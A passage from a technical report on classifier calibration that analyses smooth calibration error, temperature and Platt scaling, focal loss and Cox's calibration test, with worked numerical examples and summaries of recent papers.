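The first term is at most 2 smCE and the second can only reduce the gain, which proves the upper bound on the gap. For the lower bound, we take any permitted weight $\eta$, let $\beta=E[(y-f)\eta(f)]$, and use $\beta\eta$ as the correction. The gain is then $2\beta^2-\beta^2E[\eta(f)^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$ because $|\eta|\le 1$. If a corrected forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end brings it closer to $y$ and lowers the loss further. Some weight brings $\beta$ as close to smCE as we like, so the gap is at least smCE².

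If no gradual correction can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error (smCE) is at most 0.02. A forecast of 0.52 for a fair coin reaches this limit, since correcting it to 0.5 lowers the expected squared loss by 0.0004 and its smCE is 0.02.

An smCE of 2% is a weaker guarantee than an average calibration error of 2%. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.79 and the event happens 60% of the time, while the other half are 0.81 and the event always happens. The average calibration error is 0.19, but smCE is only 0.0019, because a gradual weight is nearly the same at 0.79 and 0.81, so the two errors almost cancel. An unrestricted correction would lower the squared loss by 0.0361, but a gradual one would lower it by only 0.0037.

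smCE measures roughly how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. In the example, changing both forecasts to 0.80 is enough. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof that smCE is always within a factor of two of the "lower distance to calibration". This distance is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated, under the most favourable assumption about the inputs behind them.

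The choice of corrections also affects what can be estimated from data. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers the largest gain that a correction could bring under any bounded proper score, not just squared loss. In general, no finite sample is large enough to estimate this gain for 1-Lipschitz corrections, but a finite sample is enough for corrections that never decrease as the forecast rises. Many standard recalibration methods, including temperature scaling with two classes, use such non-decreasing corrections.

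### Log loss needs corrections to the logits

For log loss, the theorem concerns corrections to the logit. With two classes only the difference between the two logits matters, and it equals $t=\ln(f/(1-f))$. A permitted correction adds $\eta(t)$ to it, where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz and never exceeds 4 in size. The matching error measure, *dual smooth calibration error*, weights the errors by functions of $t$ that change at most a quarter as fast as $t$ does. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

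$$2\,(\text{dual smCE})^2\le\mathrm{gap}\le 4\,(\text{dual smCE}),$$

and that the ordinary smCE is never larger than the dual one. Hence $\mathrm{smCE}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{gap}/2}$, and a gap of 0.0008 nats allows an smCE of up to 2%. This looks like Pinsker's bound, with smCE in place of the true calibration error and the gap in place of the calibration loss. The gap is never larger than the calibration loss, because it counts only what gradual corrections can remove.

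The upper half of the theorem would fail if the corrections were made to probabilities instead of logits. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.000001 to events that happen 10% of the time, and 0.999999 to an equal number of events that happen 90% of the time. The smCE is about 0.05. Moving the forecasts to 0.1 and 0.9 is a gradual change in probability, yet it reduces the log loss by about 1.06 nats. If the forecasts were more extreme, this reduction would grow without limit while smCE stayed near 0.05. On the logit scale, the same correction moves $t$ from −13.8 to −2.2, far more than the permitted 4. The permitted corrections reduce the loss by at most 0.4 nats in this example, however extreme the forecasts are.

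There is a practical reason too. Extra layers in a network normally come before the softmax, so they act on logits.

Dividing a two-class logit by a temperature of at least 0.5 is a permitted correction, provided that no logit moves by more than 4. So if the gap is small, such a temperature can't lower the loss by much. The converse is false, because the best temperature can be exactly 1 while other gradual corrections still lower the loss, as with logistic regression on the overlapping classes.

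### From two classes to confidence

Błasiok and colleagues prove their theorem for yes-or-no outcomes and leave other cases to later work. The theorem also applies to confidence calibration, with $y$ equal to 1 if the predicted class is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $f$ equal to the confidence, because the proof doesn't depend on where the forecasts and outcomes come from. If no gradual function of the confidence predicts correctness with a squared loss more than 0.0004 below that of the confidence itself, the smCE of the confidence is at most 2%.

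Even with two classes, it matters whether smCE is measured against correctness or against class 1. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.51 on inputs that always belong to class 0, and 0.49 on equally common inputs that always belong to class 1. As a forecast of class 1, its smCE is only 0.0051. But the classifier is always wrong with a confidence of 0.51, so the smCE of its confidence is 0.51. Gopalan and colleagues warn more generally that, however small smCE is, there can be a bounded proper score under which recalibration reduces the average penalty from 1 to 0. They show that adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them restores a guarantee, but only against competing forecasts that also have noise added.

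A further difficulty is that engineers minimise log loss over all classes, not a score for correctness. If the prediction is right, the two agree, since both equal $-\ln c$ for confidence $c$. If it is wrong and the true class had probability $p_Y$, the multiclass loss has two parts:

$$-\ln p_Y=-\ln(1-c)-\ln\frac{p_Y}{1-c}.$$

The first part is the log loss of the confidence as a forecast of correctness. The second depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If the image with logits 4, 2 and 0 shows a horse, the loss is 4.143 nats, with 2.016 from the first part and 2.127 from the second.

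Adding a number to the highest logit changes the confidence and rescales the other probabilities in proportion, so it doesn't change the second part of the log loss. If no gradual correction of this kind, whose size depends only on the confidence, lowers the multiclass log loss, then none lowers the log loss for correctness either, and the theorem limits the smCE of the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that a multiclass model is perfectly confidence calibrated if and only if its log loss can't be lowered by raising or lowering the probability of its preferred answer according to its confidence.

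Changing the temperature changes both parts of the loss at once. At $T=2$, the parts of the horse's loss are 1.094 and 1.313 nats. A lower multiclass log loss could therefore come entirely from better probabilities for the unlikely classes, while the confidence becomes a worse forecast of correctness. To infer confidence calibration from minimised multiclass log loss, we need a family that can correct the confidence on its own.

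### Why some networks are calibrated without recalibration

Many newer networks, including some image classifiers, are fairly well calibrated straight after training, even though their outputs are far from the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is because a few more layers could have computed any gradual correction to the outputs, so the developers or the training algorithm would already have found a correction that noticeably lowered the loss.

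One version of this argument has a proof. Let $\mu(f)$ be a penalty for complexity, such as the number of layers. Suppose that applying a permitted correction to any predictor in the family gives another predictor in the family and adds at most 1 to the penalty. Let $f^*$ have the lowest expected squared loss plus $\lambda\mu(f)$. It does at least as well as any corrected version $\kappa(f^*)$ of itself, so

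$$\mathrm{loss}(f^*)+\lambda\mu(f^*)\le\mathrm{loss}(\kappa(f^*))+\lambda\mu(f^*)+\lambda.$$

Subtracting $\lambda\mu(f^*)$ shows that no correction lowers the loss by more than $\lambda$, so the gap is at most $\lambda$ and smCE is at most $\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.0004$, an additional layer reduces the penalised loss only if it lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0004, and smCE is at most 2%.

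Błasiok and colleagues also analyse a search that keeps enlarging the model until a fixed increase in size lowers the squared loss by no more than $\alpha$. The search stops after at most $1/\alpha$ rounds, with a gap of at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.0004$, it could take 2,500 rounds, and each round requires finding the best model of its size, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

The complete explanation needs more than these proofs:

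| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A small gap implies a small smCE | Proved for yes-or-no outcomes |
| The exact minimum of loss plus penalty has a small gap, if the family contains all corrected versions of its members | Proved for unlimited data |
| Developers add layers until the test loss stops improving | Assumption about practice |
| Gradient descent acts like minimisation with a suitable penalty | Conjecture |
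| Gradient descent finds simple corrections by itself during training | Conjecture, "informal and speculative" according to Błasiok and colleagues |

*L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) replaces some of these idealisations with a finite training set and a standard penalty, the squared size of the fitted function. If the family contains all corrected versions of its members, smCE on the training data is at most $\sqrt{\lambda+e}$, where $e$ is how far the fitted function's penalised loss is above the minimum. On new data, the bound has extra terms that depend on the size of the family and the number of examples.

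They then checked which kernel methods qualify. These methods predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. One common similarity measure, the Laplace kernel, qualifies when the input is a single number, as it is when recalibrating a score. It fails with several inputs, and the Gaussian kernel fails for any number of inputs. Fujisawa and Futami prove a weaker bound for the cases that fail, but it is hard to use. Even with a million training examples, similarities of at most 1 and the most favourable $\lambda$, the bound on smCE is about 38% (at 95% probability).

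In the experiments, smCE fell as the sample grew. On simulated data with one input, both too little and too much regularisation raised smCE. But extreme regularisation brought it back towards zero for the logistic version, because the model then always forecast the overall class frequency. The results agree with the theory, but the experiments used single-number inputs, where the theory is strongest, and provide little evidence about deep networks.

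Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, come closer to common practice. They show that smCE on new data is at most smCE on the training data plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks with the number of examples. They apply this to boosted trees (sums of many decision trees), a boosted kernel method and two-layer neural networks. For boosted trees, they assume trees at least as deep as the number of input features. With 20 features, the bound then requires far more than $2^{20}$ (about a million) examples. They acknowledge that much shallower trees are often well calibrated in practice.

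The results for the kernel method and the networks assume that some function separates the two classes in the training data with a clear margin. Training can then push every forecast towards its label, which makes both smCE and the error rate small. These results don't explain how a network with a 20% error rate could have confidences that match its accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation on language models. It predicts calibration only where the model could easily learn the required correction, and they found reliable calibration only in those settings. They still assume that ordinary training makes every correction the model could easily learn. Their comparison also can't fully isolate the cause, because the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant changes much more than the loss.

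### When training loss and test loss disagree

At best, training leaves no correction that would lower the training loss, whereas calibration on new data requires that no correction would lower the test loss. The corrections that lower these two losses differ when a network fits a small training set completely. Suppose it classifies every training example correctly with 95% confidence. It is then underconfident on the training set, and raising its confidence to 99% lowers the training loss from 0.051 to 0.010 nats. If it gets 80% of new examples right, the same change raises the log loss for correctness on those examples from 0.640 to 0.929 nats. Lowering the confidence to 80% would help on new data but raise the training loss to 0.223 nats.

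So the extra-layers explanation doesn't predict good calibration for the networks that Guo and colleagues studied. Błasiok and colleagues contrast such networks, trained to fit small data sets, with newer ones trained on so much data that the training loss nearly equals the test loss. They designed their theory to be compatible with both generations of networks, so its agreement with this history is not an independent test.

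*Focal loss* multiplies the log loss $-\ln p$ of an example, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class, by $(1-p)^\gamma$. When $\gamma=0$, this is ordinary log loss. A positive $\gamma$ gives less weight to examples where $p$ is already high. Focal loss with $\gamma>0$ is not proper, but networks trained with it are often better calibrated on test data than networks trained with log loss.

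*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) illustrates this with 100 identical training inputs, 80 positive and 20 negative. Log loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.8. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ is lowest between 0.62 and 0.63, so it favours underconfidence on the training data. On new data, this underconfidence can roughly cancel the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

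Komisarenko and Kull split focal loss into a fixed function that raises confidence, followed by a proper loss. Training with focal loss is therefore equivalent to attaching the function to the end of the network, training with the proper loss, and removing the function before use. For two classes, the function is very close to temperature scaling with $1/T\approx0.95\gamma+0.85$. For $\gamma=2$, the temperature is about 0.36, so removing the function roughly divides the logits by 2.75. Komisarenko and Kull cite earlier work in which networks trained with log loss often needed temperatures between 1.5 and 3, while those trained with focal loss often needed a temperature close to 1.

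Choosing $\gamma$ thus means choosing a correction before knowing how overconfident the network will be. The best value varies widely. Komisarenko and Kull mention one study that recommends 3 and another in which 10 worked best. If the training set were so large that training and test loss matched, a network that minimised focal loss would stay underconfident on new data. With $\gamma=2$, its two-class predictions with about 63% confidence would be right 80% of the time.

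## What does fitting a temperature by log loss guarantee?

With held-out labels, the engineer can search for the $T$ with the lowest log loss instead of guessing a correction before training, as focal loss requires. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero, so fitting one number makes one equation hold on the held-out data. The fit guarantees only that equation and the lower loss when it comes to calibration.

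### The condition at the best temperature

It is easier to work with $\beta=1/T$, which multiplies the logits. If the true class is $y$, the log loss on one input is

$$-\ln p_y=-\beta z_y+\ln\sum_k e^{\beta z_k}.$$

The slope of the first term in $\beta$ is $-z_y$. The slope of the second is $\sum_k p_k z_k$, the average logit of a class drawn at random from the scaled probabilities. The average slope over $n$ held-out inputs is therefore zero when

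$$\frac1n\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik}.$$

At the temperature that minimizes log loss, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. If the true classes have lower logits on average than expected, the best temperature is higher than the current one.

One equation leaves a lot open. Take again the image with logits 4, 2 and 0. At $T=2$ its probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which predict an average logit of 3.15. If all held-out images have these logits, $T=2$ is the best temperature for each of these three mixes:

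| Cats | Dogs | Horses | Average logit of the true class | Confidence at $T=2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 3.15 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% | 3.15 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| 78.75% | 0% | 21.25% | 3.15 | 0.665 | 0.788 |

The network is calibrated only in the first mix. It is overconfident by 9 points in the second and underconfident by 12 points in the third.

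Guo and colleagues start from this equation and derive temperature scaling. Among all assignments of probability vectors to the held-out inputs that satisfy the equation, they choose the one with the highest total entropy. Maximizing the entropy with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint gives $\ln q_k=\lambda z_k+\text{constant}$ for each input. The probabilities are then proportional to $e^{\lambda z_k}$, which is temperature scaling with $T=1/\lambda$. The labels therefore affect the result only through the average logit of the true class. Two held-out sets with the same logits and the same average true-class logit get the same temperature, even if their accuracy differs at each confidence level.

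Mattei and Loureiro also characterise the tempered probabilities for a single input as the closest to the original ones, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all vectors with the same entropy. Being close to the network's original probabilities does not guarantee being close to the actual frequencies.

### Log loss equals entropy

Mattei and Loureiro also rewrite the condition in terms of losses. Since $\ln p_k$ is $\beta z_k$ minus a term that is the same for every class, the equation for logits also holds for log probabilities. At the best temperature, the average log loss on the held-out data therefore equals the average entropy of the scaled probabilities, which is the log loss we would expect if those probabilities were right. In the second row of the table, both are 0.83 nats. Guo and colleagues had already noted in a figure caption that the two are equal after scaling.

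Comparing the average log loss with the average entropy at $T=1$ shows which direction the temperature will move. If the loss is higher, the network does worse than its own probabilities imply, and the best temperature is above 1.

The loss has at most one best temperature unless every input has all its logits tied. Outside that case, its second derivative in $\beta$, which is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, is positive, so the loss curve is convex. Mattei and Loureiro conclude that a single misclassified held-out example is enough for a unique minimum. If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero, and the fit pushes all confidences to 100%. They suspect that in practice this usually means the held-out set was too small, and they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or regularising the fit slightly.

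Besides at least one misclassification, a minimum at a finite temperature requires the true class to have a higher logit, on average, than a class picked at random. Any network worth recalibrating meets this requirement. But if a two-class network has the same confidence on every input and is right only 40% of the time, its loss keeps falling as $T$ grows, and no finite temperature is best.

### With two classes, one weighted average

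With two classes, let $d$ be the difference between the higher and the lower logit, and let $m=d/T$ be the size of the scaled logit. The confidence is $c=1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the prediction is correct, the true logit exceeds the predicted average by $d(1-c)$. If it is wrong, the true logit falls short by $dc$. Writing "correct" for a variable that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases are $d(\text{correct}-c)$. Dividing by $T$ turns the condition into

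$$E[m\,(\text{correct}-c)]=0.$$

Confidence calibration requires $\text{correct}-c$ to average zero at every confidence level. Fitting a temperature by log loss only guarantees that one weighted average across all levels is zero, with more weight on confident predictions. Underconfidence at one level can therefore cancel overconfidence at another.

Suppose that a network's predictions fall into two equally common groups:

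| Group | $m$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy − confidence | Weighted by $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| B | 3 | 0.953 | 0.903 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The weighted errors cancel, so $T=1$ is optimal even with unlimited data, and temperature scaling leaves the network unchanged. But the true confidence-calibration error is 10%. Average confidence is 84.2% and accuracy is 89.2%, so even mean calibration fails by 5 points. This happens because fitting $T$ weights a calibration error in group B three times as much as one in group A, whereas mean calibration weights them equally.

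Fitting with another strictly proper score would give a different temperature. For the Brier score, the slope condition is $E[m\,c(1-c)(\text{correct}-c)]=0$. The factor $c(1-c)$ shrinks quickly as confidence approaches 1, so group B has much less influence, and the best temperature is about 0.52. This temperature raises the confidences to 0.873 and 0.997, which nearly fixes group A but makes group B worse. The calibration error is then 5.1%, about half the error under log loss.

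Now suppose the network had these confidences, 0.873 and 0.997, to begin with. Fitting a temperature by log loss gives $T\approx1.93$ and lowers them to 0.731 and 0.953. Log loss improves from 0.466 to 0.387 nats, but the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, doubles from 5.1% to 10%. A fitted temperature can therefore increase this gap even when the calibration loss falls, as it does here.

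### Choosing the temperature that matches average confidence to accuracy

An engineer who wants mean calibration can impose it directly. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, keep the single temperature but choose it so that average confidence on the held-out data equals accuracy. With $K$ classes, average confidence falls steadily from 1 to $1/K$ as $T$ rises from zero to infinity, so exactly one temperature works for any accuracy between those limits, and bisection finds it. They call the method more principled than minimising log loss because the Bayes-optimal predictor satisfies the same condition.

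For the two groups above, expectation consistency multiplies the logits by about 1.38:

| How the engineer chooses $T$ | $T$ | Confidences (A, B) | Average confidence − accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest log loss | 1.00 | 0.731, 0.953 | −5.0 points | 10.0% | 0.387 | 0.109 |
| Expectation consistency | 0.72 | 0.799, 0.984 | 0 | 8.2% | 0.404 | 0.103 |
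| Lowest Brier score | 0.52 | 0.873, 0.997 | +4.3 points | 5.1% | 0.466 | 0.101 |

Expectation consistency worsens the log loss but improves confidence calibration. Most of the calibration error remains because the method, like fitting by log loss, imposes only one equation, although this one gives all predictions equal weight. No temperature brings the error for these groups below about 4.7%.

Matching average confidence to accuracy isn't guaranteed to reduce calibration error either. Suppose the two groups had $m=0.2$ and $m=1.5$, which give confidences of 0.550 and 0.818, and their accuracies were 0.700 and 0.798. Log loss is again lowest at $T=1$, where the calibration error is 8.5%. Matching average confidence to accuracy requires multiplying the logits by about 1.6. This hardly changes the first group's confidence, makes the second group far too confident, and raises the error to 12%.

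In their experiments on real images, Clarté and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. They compared eight combinations of network and data set, using CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). These four are typical:

| Network and data | $T$ by log loss | $T$ by expectation consistency | ECE before scaling | ECE, log loss | ECE, expectation consistency |
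|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, SVHN | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in six of the eight cases, by at most half a point, and tied in the other two. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network measured on 5,000 held-out images has a standard error of about half a point, so I wouldn't read much into the ranking. For the DenseNet, neither temperature was close to the one with the lowest ECE. Clarté and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since ECE is not a proper score.

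Clarté and colleagues found larger differences between log loss and expectation consistency with simulated data. They trained logistic regression on inputs with many features, with labels generated by a logistic curve, a straight ramp or a three-step staircase. When the true curve was logistic, the two methods differed in ECE by only about 0.01 percentage points. With the staircase and 20 training examples per feature, their temperatures differed by about 30%. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in every simulated setting. In one of them, log loss gave a temperature of 1.24 and reduced ECE from 2.1% to 1.2%, while expectation consistency gave 1.35 and reduced it to 1.0%. Clarté and colleagues explain that minimising log loss over $T$ amounts to maximum likelihood for labels that follow a softmax, and that this goes wrong when they don't. The explanation fits their simulations, but the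 example with $m=0.2$ and $m=1.5$ violates the same assumption, and log loss does better there.

### Adding an intercept

*Platt scaling* is the older two-class method of which temperature scaling is a simplification. It replaces the logit $z$ for class 1 by $az+b$ and fits both numbers by log loss on held-out data. With $y=1$ for class 1 and $q$ for the new forecast, the log loss has slope $q-y$ in $b$ and $z(q-y)$ in $a$, so the best fit satisfies two equations:

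$$E[y-q]=0,\qquad E[z\,(y-q)]=0.$$

The second condition is the temperature condition again. The intercept adds the first, which makes the average forecast for class 1 equal the share of class 1. This matters when a network consistently overestimates one class, since no temperature can move a 50% forecast away from 50%. However, an intercept can change which class has the higher probability, and therefore the accuracy.

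However, the new equation is about class 1, not confidence. Suppose that half the predictions in each of the groups A and B are for class 1 and half for class 0, with the same accuracy for both classes. The errors in the predictions for class 1 then cancel the opposite errors in the mirror-image predictions for class 0. The first equation therefore already holds, and Platt scaling returns $a=1$ and $b=0$. The 10% calibration error and the 5-point gap between average confidence and accuracy both remain.

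To close that gap, the engineer has to fit the intercept to correctness instead, with $m$ in place of $z$ and "correct" in place of $y$. The two equations then become

$$E[\text{correct}-q]=0,\qquad E[m\,(\text{correct}-q)]=0.$$

Now the first equation is mean calibration. For groups A and B the fit is $a\approx0.11$ and $b\approx1.89$, which gives confidences of 0.881 and 0.903 and removes the calibration error completely. That success is a little cheap, because two parameters can match any two groups. With three equally common groups, both equations can hold while every group is off:

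| $m$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy − confidence | Weighted by $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.711 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.921 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.933 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Both columns of errors sum to zero, so the fit leaves the confidences unchanged, with a calibration error of 2.7%. Each additional parameter adds one equation that the errors must satisfy, but confidence calibration requires an equation for every confidence level.

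### Cox's test and "weak" calibration

Statisticians used the same two parameters for diagnosis long before anyone used them to repair neural networks. Austin and Steyerberg (2019) describe Cox's 1958 test as a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the forecast:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Forecasts that need no correction have an intercept of $\alpha=0$ and a slope of $\beta=1$. A slope between 0 and 1 means the forecasts vary too much, and a slope above 1 means they vary too little. If the intercept is fixed at zero, the slope is $1/T$, so a temperature of 2 corresponds to a slope of 0.5.

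A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the fitted intercept and slope could differ from 0 and 1 by chance. The test statistic is $2n$ times the drop in average log loss from fitting the parameters. If the forecasts are well calibrated, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 when only the slope is fitted, or 5.99 when both are. With 5,000 held-out examples, a fitted temperature passes the first threshold if it lowers the log loss by 0.0004 nats, so a miscalibration can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In a small sample, the fitted temperature can differ from 1 by chance. For groups A and B, the standard error of $T$ with 1,000 examples is about 0.07, so a fitted temperature of 1.05 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

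In medicine, this regression defines one level in a hierarchy. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels for forecasts of a yes-or-no event such as a disease:

| Level | Requirement | Equivalent in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast equals the event rate | First equation of Platt scaling |
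| Weak | Cox's intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Both equations of Platt scaling |
| Moderate | Among patients with forecast $q$, a fraction $q$ have the event | Canonical calibration for two classes |
| Strong | The forecast is right for every combination of predictor values | The true conditional probabilities |

Their "mean calibration" concerns the event and not the confidence, so a model can satisfy it while average confidence differs from accuracy.

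A fitted temperature provides less than weak calibration, because it comes without the equation for the intercept. Van Calster and colleagues call weak calibration weak partly because a standard logistic regression always achieves it on the data used to fit it, even when the model is badly misspecified. They simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a skewed biomarker, and fitted a model that used the biomarker without the logarithm. In a second simulation, the model left out a strong interaction between two predictors. Cox's regression showed no miscalibration in either case, but a flexible curve of event rate against forecast clearly departed from the diagonal.

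An engineer who checks the temperature by refitting $T$ to the scaled logits on the same held-out set will always get 1. Refitting on fresh data can reveal a remaining problem, but only one that another temperature could reduce.

The difference between weak and moderate calibration matters for decisions. Van Calster and colleagues prove that with moderate calibration, treating the patients whose forecast exceeds the appropriate threshold is never worse, on balance, than treating everyone or no one. Weak calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the three groups in the last table are patients, the confidences are forecasts of disease, and the accuracies are the actual disease rates. The forecasts are weakly calibrated, because Cox's intercept and slope are exactly 0 and 1. If an operation is worth its risks only when the probability of disease exceeds 94%, a doctor following the forecasts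 would operate on the third group, whose forecast is 95.3%. But only 93.3% of that group have the disease, so operating on nobody would have been better.

In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a coronary artery disease model whose forecasts failed even the weaker test. The model was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and validated on 4,888 others in Innsbruck. The validation slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the forecasts were both too extreme and too high. A temperature could have addressed only the first problem. With the slope held at 1, an intercept of −1.04 lowers a 50% forecast to 26%.

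They also warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal. Still, they consider it defensible to check only these two numbers when data are scarce, since a precise curve needs many more patients. They repeat, with some caution, an earlier suggestion of at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

### What a fitted temperature is evidence of

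If a network is canonically calibrated, no recalibration function can lower its expected log loss, so $T=1$ is optimal. A fitted temperature that differs from 1 by more than chance would explain is evidence of miscalibration. With two classes, it is also evidence against confidence calibration. If the network were confidence calibrated, $\text{correct}-c$ would average zero at every confidence level, so the weighted average that fitting sets to zero would already be zero at $T=1$.

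With more classes, temperature scaling can miscalibrate a confidence that was already calibrated. Suppose that a network gives every image a logit of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for horse, and that 86.7% of the images show cats, none show dogs and 13.3% show horses. The network's confidence of 0.867 is correct, but its probabilities for dogs and horses are wrong. The temperature that minimizes log loss is about 1.4, because the images that aren't cats all show horses, the class with the lowest logit, and a higher temperature raises that class's probability. Scaling lowers the log loss from 0.676 to 0.641 nats, but it also lowers the confidence to 0.776, which is 9 points too low.

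The inference from $T=1$ to calibration is weaker still. Mattei and Loureiro remark that the hypothesis $\beta=1$ in Cox's test "indeed implies perfect calibration". That is true if the right correction is some temperature, which the test takes for granted. In that case the actual class frequencies satisfy

$$\ln\frac{C_j}{C_k}=\frac{z_j-z_k}{T^*}$$

for every pair of classes and every input, with the same $T^*$ throughout. Strict properness then does the rest: log loss is lowest at $T^*$ for each probability vector separately, hence also on average, and the scaled network is canonically calibrated. Without this assumption, groups A and B are a counterexample, with $T=1$ and a 10% error.

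The engineer can partly test the assumption that the right correction is a temperature. If it is, minimising log loss and matching average confidence to accuracy must give the same $T$, up to sampling error. In the eight image experiments of Clarté and colleagues, the two temperatures were within 9% of each other, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the assumption. A more direct check is to fit separate temperatures for low-confidence and high-confidence predictions. Fitted separately, group A needs $T\approx0.50$ and group B needs $T\approx1.35$, so the overall fit of $T=1$ suits neither.

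## When does one temperature fail, and do more flexible recalibrators do better?

Groups A and B needed different temperatures, so no single $T$ could calibrate both. For some other classifiers, a single $T$ is exactly the right correction, depending on how the logits are distributed within each class.

### When one temperature is enough

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe a two-class case in which temperature scaling works perfectly. The classes are equally common, the inputs in each follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the two means are mirror images around zero. The classifier's logit $t$ for class 1 is a weighted sum of the input's features. It therefore follows a normal distribution with some mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ in class 1, and with mean $-\mu$ and the same variance in class 0. The true log odds at logit $t$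 are the log of the ratio of the two densities:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid t)}{P(Y=0\mid t)}=\frac{(t+\mu)^2-(t-\mu)^2}{2v}=\frac{2\mu}{v}\,t.$$

The right correction multiplies every logit by $2\mu/v$, which is temperature scaling with $T=v/(2\mu)$. If $\mu=2$ and $v=8$, then $T=2$. A logit of 4 becomes 2, which lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.881. The correction removes all the calibration loss even if the classifier's weights are poor, as long as $\mu$ is positive.

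Small departures from this case require more than a temperature. If class 1 is nine times as common as class 0, the log odds rise by $\ln 9\approx2.2$ at every logit, and the correction needs an intercept. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also needs a term in $t^2$ if the variances differ. Suppose the logits have mean 1 and variance 4 in class 1, and mean −1 and variance 1 in class 0. At a logit of −4, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1.8%, but its actual frequency is 66%, because the wider distribution extends further in both directions. At a logit of −1.7, the frequency is only 20%. The correct probability first falls and then rises as the logit increases, so no temperature or intercept can produce it.

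With more than two classes, a single temperature can fail even when the covariances are equal. The right correction then generally requires a full matrix of coefficients and an intercept for each class. Unequal covariances add quadratic terms.

If temperature scaling can remove most of a network's calibration loss after training, it makes sense to choose the network by the rest of its loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the loss while training an image network on CIFAR-10. The two parts reached their minima at different times, so stopping when validation log loss is lowest is a compromise between them. They instead stopped when the validation loss after temperature scaling was lowest. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this gave a lower test log loss than the usual stopping rule followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most tabular data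 sets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were noisy.

### Overlapping classes and overfitted networks

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling fails for certain networks. In the simplest version of the data, $k$ equally common classes come in pairs. Each class's inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the two intervals in a pair are offset by $\alpha$, so they coincide when $\alpha=0$ and only touch when $\alpha=1$. Where they overlap, each of the two classes has a true probability of 0.5. The general version allows inputs with many features and lets a class overlap with several others.

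They make two assumptions about the trained network:

- At every training input, the logit of the labelled class is more than $\ln k$ above all the others, and the other logits lie within a bounded distance of each other.
- Around many training inputs in the shared regions, the logit of the labelled class hardly changes within a small neighbourhood.

When a new input falls in the region shared by classes 1 and 2, close to a training example of class 1, the network gives class 1 a high logit and all the other classes much lower logits that are similar to each other. But half of these new inputs belong to class 2. A higher temperature raises the probability of class 2, but it also raises the probability of every class except 1 and 2 by a similar amount, so the probability of class 2 never gets far above $1/k$. The log loss on inputs from class 2 is therefore about $\ln k$ nats or more at any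 temperature, compared with $\ln 2$ under the true probabilities.

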